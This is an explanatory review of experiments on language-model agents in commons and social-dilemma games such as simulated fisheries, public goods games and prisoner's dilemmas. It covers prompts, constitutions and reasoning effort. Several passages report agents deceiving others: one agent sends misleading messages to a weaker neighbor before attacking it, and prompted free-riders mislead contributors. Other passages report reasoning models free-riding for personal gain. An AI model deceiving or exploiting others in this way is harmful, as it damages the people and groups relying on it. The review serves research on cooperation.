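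Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models, like people, try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A more mundane explanation may be that a model carelessly picks a large number, which empties a lake but cleans a house. Either way, a model can pass one version and fail the other with the same ability to calculate, so that ability can't fully explain the results.

### Universalization

Piatti and colleagues took their remedy, universalization, from moral philosophy. It means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it, an idea that goes back at least to Kant. Psychologists have found that people use it when judging behavior in social dilemmas. For example, a fisher might think it reasonable to take as much as possible, then realize that the lake would be empty if all five fishers did the same.

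The researchers turned this into the sentence that later kept the GPT-4o-mini group's lake alive, and added it to each agent's memory. The program updated the limit in the sentence as the stock changed. Average survival time rose by about four months, total gain by 29 units per agent and efficiency by 24 percentage points. (The researchers left out Claude 3 Opus, which was expensive to run, and cases where the groups already survived every time.)

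The benefit varied by model and scenario. In the fishery, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B went from depleting every lake to sustaining every lake, but Llama-2-13B still emptied its lakes in the first month. Llama-3-70B also succeeded in every pollution run, but all its pastures were still bare after a month, even though the sentence stated a limit the model could already calculate. The pasture version of the sentence was worded awkwardly, which may have confused the model.

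The sentence is flawed as a test of moral reasoning because it doesn't require the agent to judge anything and it supplies the answer to the hardest calculation in the game. It also gives all five agents the same number before the first harvest, when they cannot talk. The earlier examples of fishers forecasting one another's catches showed how much that could matter. An agent that knows the others have also read "10 tons" has an obvious amount to take and a reason to expect the others to take it.

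GPT-4o's results suggest that much of the added sentence's effect came from the number in it. GPT-4o's fishers had always kept the lake alive, but they had caught less than they safely could. With the added sentence, each fisher's total gain rose from about 71 tons to 117, and Curvo and colleagues found almost the same change, from 71 to 116. Learning that 10 tons is safe would lead a restrained fisher to catch 60% more, whereas a purely moral appeal to think of everyone normally wouldn't.

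Two other reproduction studies varied the prompt to separate the effect of the number in the universalization sentence from the effect of its principle. In *Reproducibility Study*, Silverio and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the sentence helps, but attributed most of the gain to the number. They also tried other styles of social reasoning, and prompts with explicit numbers consistently outperformed abstract ethical ones.

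van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, wrote versions of universalization at several levels of abstraction. They also tried a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing which position in society one will occupy. Older models gained a lot from an explicit limit, while newer ones coped better when the limit was only implied. That is what one would expect if the newer models can fill in the number themselves. (The veil may be a weak treatment at this particular lake, because all five fishers have the same powers and needs, so there is little to be ignorant of.)

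The original experiment is therefore good evidence that telling agents the limit saves lakes, but poor evidence that moral reflection does. In the fishery problems, Llama-3-70B calculated the limit correctly every time when told to assume equal catches, yet it lost every lake until the sentence gave it that number. Its failure seems to have come less from poor arithmetic than from not routinely working out the limit before choosing a catch.

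### What these runs can't show about values

None of the agents in the main experiments had instructions to care about the others, and even a selfish fisher can have good reason to protect the lake. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether caring agents would have done better.

They also don't measure the models' own inclinations very cleanly. Piatti and colleagues tried to write neutral instructions, but neutrality is hard to achieve. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added statements about how the fishers regarded one another. They ran groups of three on four models, including GPT-4.1, and combined several measures, mainly survival and over-usage, into one score. In 11 of 12 comparisons, groups told that every relationship was neutral scored lower than groups told nothing about relationships.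 Small differences between two prompts or two models therefore deserve some suspicion, since even a sentence meant to change nothing can make groups do worse.

### Later models have passed the old ceiling

Piatti and colleagues' finding that only the largest and most powerful models ever managed a resource sustainably no longer holds. Curvo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from the end of 2024, in the unmodified fishery. Without the universalization sentence, its groups lasted all twelve months in every run, with no over-usage and an average gain of 119.4 tons out of 120.

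Silverio and colleagues later reached a sustainable outcome with a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which has about 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Llama-3-70B, which has five times as many, had depleted the fish in every simulated lake in 2024. Silverio and colleagues explicitly reject the claim that only the largest models can fish sustainably. Their small model had learned from a reasoning model, and van Erven and colleagues likewise found that models trained to reason did better than general-purpose models of similar size.

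Open models, including some small ones, can now do what two commercial models could do in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 also uses nearly all of the available catch, whereas GPT-4o left about 40% of it uncaught. Comparing DeepSeek-V3's perfect record with the old 54% would be misleading, because that figure averaged three scenarios and GPT-4o was already at 100% in the fishery.

Many experiments from 2026 change the game, so their scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. *Can Agents Adapt* and similar studies, for instance, let the agents govern themselves.

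The full title of the first paper, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), suggests how far such work has moved from simple fishery simulations.

In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four equal agents shared a $120 pool for twelve rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to a maximum of $120. OpenAI's GPT-5 and its reasoning model o3 kept the pool going in all five runs, while o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, did so in two. GPT-4o-mini also succeeded every time, which suggests that this game is relatively easy.

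The payoffs explain why. An agent earned one point for every $3 it took, plus a quarter of whatever the group left in the pool. Taking an extra $3 therefore raised the agent's score by 0.25 points in that round and lowered the other three agents' combined score by 2.25. To hold back, an agent needed to weight the others' points at only about 0.11 of its own, compared with 0.375 in the fishery. The group could get its highest score by taking nothing. GPT-5's groups took almost exactly the sustainable amount and earned 925 points, while GPT-4o-mini's groups took less and earned 1,032.

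In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) made the fishery harder by removing all discussion. They used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from February 2026, and ran each scenario 50 times. With a plain prompt, the lake lasted an average of 46.5% of the twelve months, or between five and six months. The pasture lasted 21% and the river 12%. In 2024, GPT-4o groups without discussion had sustained the lake for the full year, so newer models do not always manage the fishery better.

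Yuan and colleagues then changed how the agents reasoned, without telling them the limit or appealing to their morals. Their prompt has each agent decide whether the group should share a task, divide it or take turns, then work out a division and do its own part. This is close to the team reasoning described earlier. The lake now lasted 99% of the year, and the group caught 550 tons of a possible 600.

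Prompts that had the agents predict one another gave mixed results. Two helped, though less than the division prompt did. A third, which had each agent infer the others' intentions and plan around them, cut the lake's survival time to 29% of the year. Yuan and colleagues think an agent that expects the others to harvest takes this as a reason to harvest first.

Agents can divide a resource among themselves and still overuse it if they start from the wrong total. When the researchers removed the step in which agents check whether their claims on the resource overlap, average survival across the three scenarios fell from 85% to 58% of the year. The agents still divided the resource, but they split the whole stock instead of the half they could safely take. With a full lake, each agent's share would be 20 tons, the same catch that emptied GPT-4o-mini's lake in its first month.

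## Agents given prosocial instructions or constitutions

Researchers can also write values into the prompt and leave the agents to work out how to act on them. This should help most groups if they fail mainly because their members don't care about one another. If they fail mainly because members can't work out what a caring agent would do, it should help only the groups whose members already can.

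### Altruists who starve

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishery that is harder to understand than GovSim's. Ten villagers share a lake, and each must eat a fixed amount of fish every day. Each villager chooses a fishing effort from 0 to 1 and catches an amount proportional to that effort and to the stock. The prompt gives no formula for the catch or for how fast the fish breed, so the villagers must infer both from one another's efforts and running totals. A villager whose total falls below zero starves.

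If *R* fish remain after the day's catch and the lake can hold *K*, the stock grows by

*rR*(1 − *R*/*K*)

which is largest when the lake is half full. The researchers list a capacity of 300 fish, with a growth rate *r* of 0.2 for a poor lake and 0.6 for a rich one. The poor lake can therefore replace at most 15 fish a day, or 1.5 per villager, and the rich one 45, or 4.5 per villager. Villagers can go wrong in either direction, because overfishing empties the lake and underfishing starves them.

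Each villager started with a short personal rule, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists or "Take as much as you can before others do" for selfish villagers. The researchers tested groups with no altruists, half altruists and only altruists. They used seven models and ran each combination ten times in each lake, for at most 50 days per run. Every day, the villagers could also punish one another, rewrite their own rules, and propose and vote on a rule for the whole community. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first villager starved, so a short survival time doesn't always mean the lake was empty.

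In the poor lake, starting with altruistic rules helped groups running on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) last longer. Groups running on smaller models overfished and collapsed early, whatever rules they started with. In the rich lake, groups running on smaller models often lasted longer when they started with selfish rules, and some altruistic groups caught so little that a villager starved. One of the altruistic rules was "Fish only what you need to feed your family," which leaves no reserve for a bad day.

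Gupta and colleagues then ran an analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation in survival time goes with each feature of the experiment:

| Source of variation | Poor lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| Which model the villagers ran on | 6% | 28% |
| Share of altruists at the start | 2% | 2% |
| Particular combinations of model and share | 11% | 4% |
| Differences among runs with the same setup | 81% | 66% |

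In the rich lake, the choice of model explained fourteen times as much of the variation in results as the share of altruists did. The gap was smaller in the poor lake, where the share of altruists had no clear effect on its own (*p* = 0.106), but its effect depended on the model (*p* = 0.012). That fits the finding that altruism helped only the larger models. The finding that selfish starts suit smaller models in the rich lake is less certain, because the interaction between model and share of altruists there could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.449). Results also varied widely between runs of the same setup, so ten runs per setup is not many.

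The community rules suggest that the villagers had mistaken beliefs about how to preserve the lake. In one example from the rich lake, a DeepSeek-R1 group began by proposing that everyone fish at full effort "to ensure the lake remains at max capacity." The aim was prosocial, but the group was wrong that full effort would achieve it. By day 10 the group had cut its target to 0.6, while a GPT-4o group that also began at full effort took until day 30 to reach that level. DeepSeek-R1 groups lasted significantly longer in the rich lake than groups on any other model. The prompt format may have favored them, since it asked for only a number with no explanation, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, works through a problem before answering anyway.

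### What voting and imitation added

In the full simulation, villagers could see how well others were doing and imitate them, and the group voted on a shared rule. The researchers also tested three of the models without one or both of these features. With neither, groups lasted an average of 16.2 days across both lakes and all starting mixes. They lasted 17.6 days with imitation alone and 27.1 days with voting alone. The published averages imply about 23 days with both, so adding imitation to voting seems to have shortened survival.

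Groups that only voted lasted 38.2 days when their members started out selfish, which implies about 21.5 days for the mixed and altruistic groups. A shared rule therefore improved survival more than altruistic starting values did, and it helped villagers who started out selfish the most. Gupta and colleagues suggest that imitation makes selfish groups unstable because members copy whoever is winning in the short term. Voting alone didn't help every model. GPT-4o groups that only voted lasted 16.7 days, compared with 32.3 for the other two models.

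### When kindness prevents violence

Prompting agents to be kind seems more useful when they can attack one another. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents who each needed about one unit of resources a day. Three factories could together produce at most 25 units, and only if enough agents worked in each. Agents could share what they had, look for better workplaces or attack their neighbors. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values at a time.

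Weakening benevolence in every agent caused the population to collapse quickly. Outcomes changed abruptly once about a quarter of the agents had weakened benevolence. In one run, an agent without benevolence chose a weaker neighbor and sent it misleading messages before attacking. Strengthening benevolence increased cooperation and made the distribution of resources more equal, although average output per agent fell from 1.3 units to 1.2.

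These findings are compatible with the fishery results because the instructions asked for different things. The altruistic rules in Gupta and colleagues' simulation mostly told villagers to take less, which is harmful when the lake has plenty of fish. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, benevolence meant giving gifts instead of raiding, and raids hurt the group however plentiful resources are. Weakening a value is also a strong intervention. Prompting agents to be less kind than usual can show that unkind agents wreck a community, but not that ordinary assistant models need to be kinder.

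Less predictably, weakening respect for tradition made the community more stable, and strengthening benevolence was associated with more flattery. GPT-5 labeled the agents' behavior from the logs, so the flattery result depends partly on how GPT-5 classifies flattery. Someone choosing values for a group of agents by intuition could easily choose badly.

### Helpful agents that talk instead of building

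Developers often describe the assistant they want as helpful, harmless and honest. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) turned those words into a constitution, a list of plain-language rules in every agent's prompt. They tested it on six agents on a grid of 36 squares. Three agents needed 150 units of wood to build a shelter, and the other three needed 120 units of stone and 30 gems to build a market. On each of 40 turns, an agent could take one action, such as moving, gathering materials, depositing them, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, the program eliminated the agent that had deposited the least.

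The researchers scored each run as

0.5 × (share of building completed) + 0.3 × (share of agents alive) − 0.2 × (conflict)

and raised any negative score to zero. Four eliminations leave at most two of the six agents alive, so the best possible score is 0.6. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Constitution | Building completed | Agents alive | Conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoarding | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
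| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution came from a search that started with the sabotage rules. Over 30 rounds, a language model rewrote the rules, and the program kept the versions that scored well.

The helpful constitution and the evolved one both led to no conflict and left two agents alive, so the difference in their scores comes entirely from building. The helpful agents built barely more than the saboteurs did. They spent 62% of their actions on messages and gifts, compared with less than 1% under the evolved rules. One agent that was already carrying wood reasoned that honesty called for sharing information, so it announced where it had found the wood instead of depositing it. Another constitution, "Altruistic Helper," scored only 0.22 because its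 agents kept handing materials to one another.

The evolved rules need much less interpretation. The highest-priority rule begins, "If carrying any resource your team needs, use DEPOSIT_RESOURCES immediately." Another says, "Do NOT broadcast unless finding a rich cluster." When every agent follows rules like these, each can predict what its teammates will do without asking them.

This is one of the clearer examples of a competence failure. The agents followed the instruction to be harmless and tried to help, but did so badly. It is weaker evidence about whether agents will make sacrifices for a group, because the program eliminated whoever deposited the least, which gave even a selfish agent a reason to deposit quickly.

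There are some reasons to doubt the size of the gap. The same model, GPT-OSS-120B, ran all the agents and rewrote the rules. The search selected rules using the same score and the same small world later used to evaluate them, and two of the ten final runs came from the search itself. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective when it designed its constitution, but the prompt they print explains the game without mentioning the score. They also didn't test the obvious combination of the helpful constitution and a rule to deposit first.

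The published rules don't quite match the reported building progress. Under these rules, the six agents have at most 180 turns among them after eliminations, and each gathering action yields one unit, but completing 91% of the building would take well over 200 units. Gathering must have worked differently from the description, so the building figures are better for comparing constitutions than for judging how much the agents did.

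*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, shows how much the choice of score matters. The researchers gave three agents rules telling them to contribute generously and punish free-riders, and three others rules telling them to free-ride and send misleading messages. A search then rewrote each side's rules in turn. Over 30 rounds, the free-riders' score rose from 0.18 to 0.78, level with the contributors'. The researchers credit punishment, which made it costly to contribute nothing. But the score counted use of the common fund as productivity and ignored the money a free-rider kept, so it directly rewarded turning free-riders into contributors. In another run, the researchers scored the free-riders only on how badly the contributors did, and the contributors' score stayed below 0.29.

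### Moral stakes without an instruction to be moral

A prompt can also make the moral stakes of a choice obvious without telling the agent what to value. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models this way in a set of games called MoralSim. Each model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game, in a neutral version and three moral settings. In one setting, two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In another, rival companies chose whether to protect users' privacy. In the third, rival companies chose whether to make a cleaning product safe for the environment.

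In the privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma, two companies compete for, say, 88 new users, each worth one unit of profit. If both respect privacy, they get 44 users each. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both violate it, a scandal cuts the total to 60, or 30 each.

The other player followed a fixed script in the main experiments, always cooperating or always defecting, and the players couldn't talk. The model therefore had no partner to persuade and, after a few rounds, little left to predict. The prompt also gave the agent no explicit goal, whereas GovSim's standard prompt includes an instruction about long-run income. These choices make it easier to attribute a low score to unwillingness than it is to attribute an empty lake in GovSim to the same cause. Other explanations remain possible, because a model told that it is a chief executive may assume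 that its job is to make money.

Moral settings raised cooperation in every model, but by very different amounts. The figures below combine the share of rounds in which a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma with the share of its money it contributed in the public goods game.

| Model | Neutral version | Moral settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
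| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

All nine models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, and comparing it with the fishery results is more useful. GPT-4o-mini ranks first in MoralSim but emptied its lake in the first month, while DeepSeek-V3 ranks near the bottom but sustained its lake in every run. The two studies may have used different releases of DeepSeek-V3. If MoralSim measures something like good values, those values were neither sufficient nor necessary to save a lake. This fits the earlier argument that a selfish fisher with foresight has good reason to protect the stock.

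The same model could also behave very differently between games, which the averages don't show. In the public goods version of the contract setting, DeepSeek-R1 reported all its earnings when its partner was honest, but in the prisoner's dilemma version it almost never reported truthfully, even when its partner was honest. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma prompt may make cheating look acceptable because it lists cheating as an option and states the result.

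Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior depended more on the other player. In runs of the environmental public goods game where the company couldn't go bankrupt, Claude contributed 97% of the required amount when the company cooperated and 36% when the company contributed nothing. This resembles the agent described earlier that cares only about those who cooperate. Adding a risk of bankruptcy lowered every model's average cooperation.

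It is less clear what kind of value the public goods scores measure. In all three moral settings, the two players together get back as much money as they put in, split evenly, so a player who contributes one coin loses half a coin and the other player gains half a coin. With two players and a multiplier of 1, the earlier formula gives a required weight of *w* = 1, so even an agent that counts the other player as much as itself has no reason to contribute for that player's sake. It might still contribute to honor the contract, or to protect users or the environment. Models generally cooperated most in the contract setting, which suggests that a signed promise influenced them more than harm to strangers did. The players were also partners in that setting and competitors in the other two, which could have affected how much they cooperated.

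### Telling agents about one another

That possibility is easier to test by changing only what the agents know about their relationship. Shen and colleagues, who found that neutral statements made most groups do worse, also tried friendly and hostile statements in GovSim's fishery. These described how the fishers felt about one another, how far they trusted what the others said, or how readily they followed one another's suggestions. Each relationship was scored from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Every fisher saw all the scores and was told to consider them in every decision.

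In groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, changing every relationship from −1 to 1 raised the combined score by more than 80 points out of 100, whichever kind of relationship the prompt described. Across four models and three kinds of relationship, 10 of the 12 differences were clearly positive, and the two unclear ones were both from Qwen-3-32B.

The gains look much smaller when compared with groups that had no relationship statements. Groups of five friendly GPT-4.1 agents scored about the same as groups without them, so for this model, hostility seems to lower scores far more than friendliness raises them. Llama-3.3-70B gained a lot in several versions, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B sometimes improved and sometimes got worse. A study that compared only friendly and hostile agents would overstate the benefit of telling ordinary agents to be friendly.

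Shen and colleagues also had teams of three models debate multiple-choice questions. When one team's prompts described the members as very willing to follow one another's suggestions, 32% of initial disagreements ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer, compared with 11% under the opposite description. The same tendency could hurt a fishery, because agreeable fishers will probably settle on a catch limit quickly, even when it is too high for the lake.

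Agents can carry out a prosocial instruction differently depending on who they are told the other player is. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play a 20-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6. Some prompts began, "Prioritize collective welfare." An agent following that instruction should contribute everything, since each point contributed produces 1.6 points for the pair. But when both players had this prompt, all four models contributed less if the researchers falsely told them that they were playing against themselves. The average drop ranged from 0.4 to 2.8 points per round, out of a possible 10.

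It's hard to see why concern for collective welfare would produce that result, since expecting the other player to make the same choice should, if anything, make cooperation more attractive. A second experiment used reworded prompts that didn't repeat the rules every round or ask for reasoning. For pairs with the collective instruction, the differences shrank to less than half a point, and one model contributed slightly more against its supposed twin. The original effect may therefore have come partly from the repeated reminders, which Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes mentioned during play.

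### Why an instruction isn't proof of a value

GPT-4.1 fishes sustainably when the prompt describes the other agents as friends, but depletes the lake when it describes them as enemies. Both results could come from a single disposition to play the role the prompt assigns. Good behavior under a prosocial prompt is therefore evidence that the model can act kindly when told to, but weak evidence about what it would do under a different prompt.

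Some researchers want this flexibility because they use language models to imitate people. They often rely on social value orientation, a psychological measure, expressed as an angle, of how much weight a person gives to others' rewards. Someone who cares only about their own reward scores 0 degrees, and someone who gives equal weight to their own reward and the average of everyone else's scores 45 degrees. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the measure to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to continue or stop. The goal is to match human choices, including selfish ones.

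Models don't always fully adopt the role they are assigned. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) gave agents such angles in Port of Mars, a game about maintaining a shared settlement. Selfish agents proposed lopsided trades far more often than prosocial ones. But the researchers raise the possibility that the models have prosocial habits that a selfish prompt can't fully override. Another explanation they offer is that the agents communicated more consistently than people do.

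Gupta and colleagues let simulated villagers rewrite their own rules every day, which roughly tests how long prompted values last. By the end of the runs, the rules differed more between models than between altruistic and selfish starts. This suggests that a model's usual tendencies matter more over time than a sentence it received on the first day. Zhang and colleagues warn that prompting produces temporary biases and may change several values at once, so their results don't show what would happen if a model had acquired those values in training.

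Prompts can still help separate the causes of failure if there is evidence that the agents followed them. The helpful, harmless and honest agents never attacked anyone, so their unfinished buildings suggest poor judgment about how to help. A group that receives a prosocial prompt and still empties its lake is harder to interpret, because it may have ignored the prompt or tried to follow it and failed. Such failures aren't always due to a lack of information. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, a short note telling agents what to want changed how they voted on removing members, while an explanation of the resource mathematics had little effect.

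A more specific instruction, such as one to maximize the whole group's revenue, is less ambiguous. An agent that understands the game and has that goal has no good reason to withhold help it can give without losing anything.

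## Experiments that vary how much a model reasons

Researchers can also keep an agent's instructions fixed and vary how much it reasons before it acts. In two widely discussed experiments from 2025, more reasoning was mostly associated with less cooperation. It should have helped if groups fail mainly because their members can't foresee the consequences of their choices.

### More steps, fewer contributions

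In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play one round of a four-player public goods game. Each player had 100 points and could contribute all or none of them. Contributions were doubled, as in the earlier four-player example, so contributing left a player 50 points worse off and gave the other three 150 points in total.

When GPT-4o answered immediately, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. The researchers also had it write a chain of thought, a list of reasoning steps, before choosing. Cooperation dropped sharply at five or six steps and didn't recover with more steps. With fifteen, GPT-4o contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions, by about 58%.

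GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one of its five-step lists ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest." The prompt hadn't mentioned self-interest or given the model any goal. If the goal is self-interest, keeping the points is the correct choice, and better arithmetic won't change that. A single example doesn't show how often this happened, but it suggests that a longer analysis can change the goal as well as the calculation.

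Li and Shirado next compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same four developers. They added a one-round prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give a partner who has none. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Model | Contributed to the public good | Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | Average gift in the dictator game |
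|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 95% | 50 points |
| o1 | 20% | 16% | 42 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 96% | 47 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% | 3% | 30 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 3% | 49 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 28 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | 100% | 41 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93% | 96% | 32 points |

The reasoning version gave less in every comparison, but Claude barely changed in the two social dilemmas. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because extended thinking is a setting on one model. The other pairs are separate models that may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 kept its points most of the time even without reasoning at length, so reasoning can't be the only source of free-riding.

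The researchers also had groups of four play ten rounds, without telling them in advance that the game would repeat. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals seem to count only the points that contributions added. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so four players can add at most 4,000 points in ten rounds. The o1 groups earned less than a fifth of that.

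In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. Over time, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed somewhat more. In groups with two of each model, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. This is closer to Hardin's story of the spoiled angels than any result from GovSim's fishery, where the greedy newcomer never emptied the lake.

### A choice about punishment

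Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a similar gap in the seven-agent game described earlier, in which each agent chooses between two institutions every round. The agents played fifteen rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. In the sanctioning institution, members saw one another's contributions and could spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. The other institution allowed neither rewards nor punishments. The agents couldn't talk, and the program reshuffled their identities every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

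The first row below comes from the human experiment that the researchers based their design on. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Each player earns 52 tokens a round if all seven contribute everything and nobody punishes, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning institution | Free-riding | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
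| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the final rounds | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
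| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The researchers identified four patterns in contributions over time. The four ordinary models reached high contributions and sustained them. Contributions from o1-mini declined until they collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed roughly the same amount whatever happened. Both o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini alternated between contributing and free-riding.

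The o3-mini rows complicate the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation, because the model's average contribution rose with reasoning effort across three settings. (The high setting and o1-preview had one run each, compared with five for the others.) Yet the average payoff fell as effort rose, because the agents punished one another more. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment removes four from the group's total, including the token spent. At high effort, the agents ended up with less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

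People in the original experiment handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, but all the models preferred rewards. GPT-4o almost never punished anyone and had the highest payoff, even though Llama contributed 5 more tokens per round than GPT-4o did.

Punishment could in principle make contributing more profitable than free-riding. In an institution with all seven agents, a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains about 15 compared with contributing them. If each of the other six then spends one token on punishment, that member loses 18. But o1-mini mostly chose the institution without sanctions, and one of its explanations was that free-riding there was the "optimal strategy to maximize personal gain". That is correct for a single round, but over the whole game its groups earned about 7 tokens less per agent per round than Llama's.

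The ordinary models' explanations also suggest motives other than generosity. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons that agents gave for their contributions. Cooperative arguments appeared in 91.5% of the explanations from the cooperative models and 28.1% of those from o1-mini. But payoff maximization also appeared in 84.5% of the cooperative models' explanations. In one round, Llama's explanation included the prediction that giving all 20 tokens would raise its own earnings. Contributing by itself loses tokens, so the prediction could be right only if later rewards or other agents' responses made up the loss. Some contributions that look generous may result from a failure to account for that loss.

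The ordinary models also did some reasoning in this experiment, since every agent was asked to justify its decisions and told to "reason deeply" when choosing an institution. GPT-4o still kept contributing, although writing out a chain of thought had made it much less cooperative in Li and Shirado's single-round experiment. Repetition, the chance of rewards, or the wording could explain the difference.

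### Does the payoff structure explain the results?

In renewable-resource games, by contrast, the evidence mostly links reasoning with better outcomes. A small model that had learned from a reasoning model sustained GovSim's fishery. In another reproduction, models trained to reason outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. DeepSeek-R1's villagers lasted longest in the rich-lake simulation described earlier.

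A possible explanation is that reasoning makes a model better at finding whatever the game rewards. A selfish player gains by limiting its catch at the lake, as long as the others do too, but by contributing nothing in a single-round public goods game. DeepSeek-R1 fits this explanation well, since it never contributed in Li and Shirado's game but did well in a fishery.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. Models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, and also a "harmony game", in which cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. Even a selfish player who understands the harmony game should always cooperate. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated in it only about 60% of the time. GPT-4o's rationale in one case was that defecting was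 safer because its partner had a competitive reputation and both had defected in the previous round. The newer reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated every time.

In the prisoner's dilemma, these newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. Their overall rates ranged from 52% to 57%, compared with 57% for Claude 3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. The newer reasoning models were therefore good at recognizing when cooperation would benefit them, and were not less cooperative in general.

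Payoffs explain the models' behavior less well in the last round. A selfish player should defect then, even against a generous partner, because no later rounds can be affected. GPT-5.2 always defected, but Claude always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise responded partly to the partner's facial expressions. All three had played the harmony game perfectly, so a failure to understand payoffs is unlikely to explain these differences. It seems more likely that the models had different goals or followed different habits.

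The newer models differ from the older ones in size and training as well as reasoning, which weakens the comparison. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still did better than the older ones in the harmony game. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training rather than from longer thinking before each move.

### Reasoning that stops after one round

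A model can also calculate correctly but solve the wrong problem. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open reasoning models and two non-reasoning models in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma, with a prompt to maximize their total score. In each round, each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0.

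The reasoning model Qwen3-8B often worked out the expected payoff for the current round only. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* and defecting earns

5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1

which is always more. The algebra is right, but it treats *p* as fixed, when the partner's next choice depends on what the model does now. Jung and colleagues' generous partners always cooperated after the model did. Always cooperating with them therefore earned 3 points a round, while their published settings imply that always defecting earned an average of only about 1.6 or 2.2, depending on the partner. By defecting, the model gave up points that it had explicit instructions to pursue.

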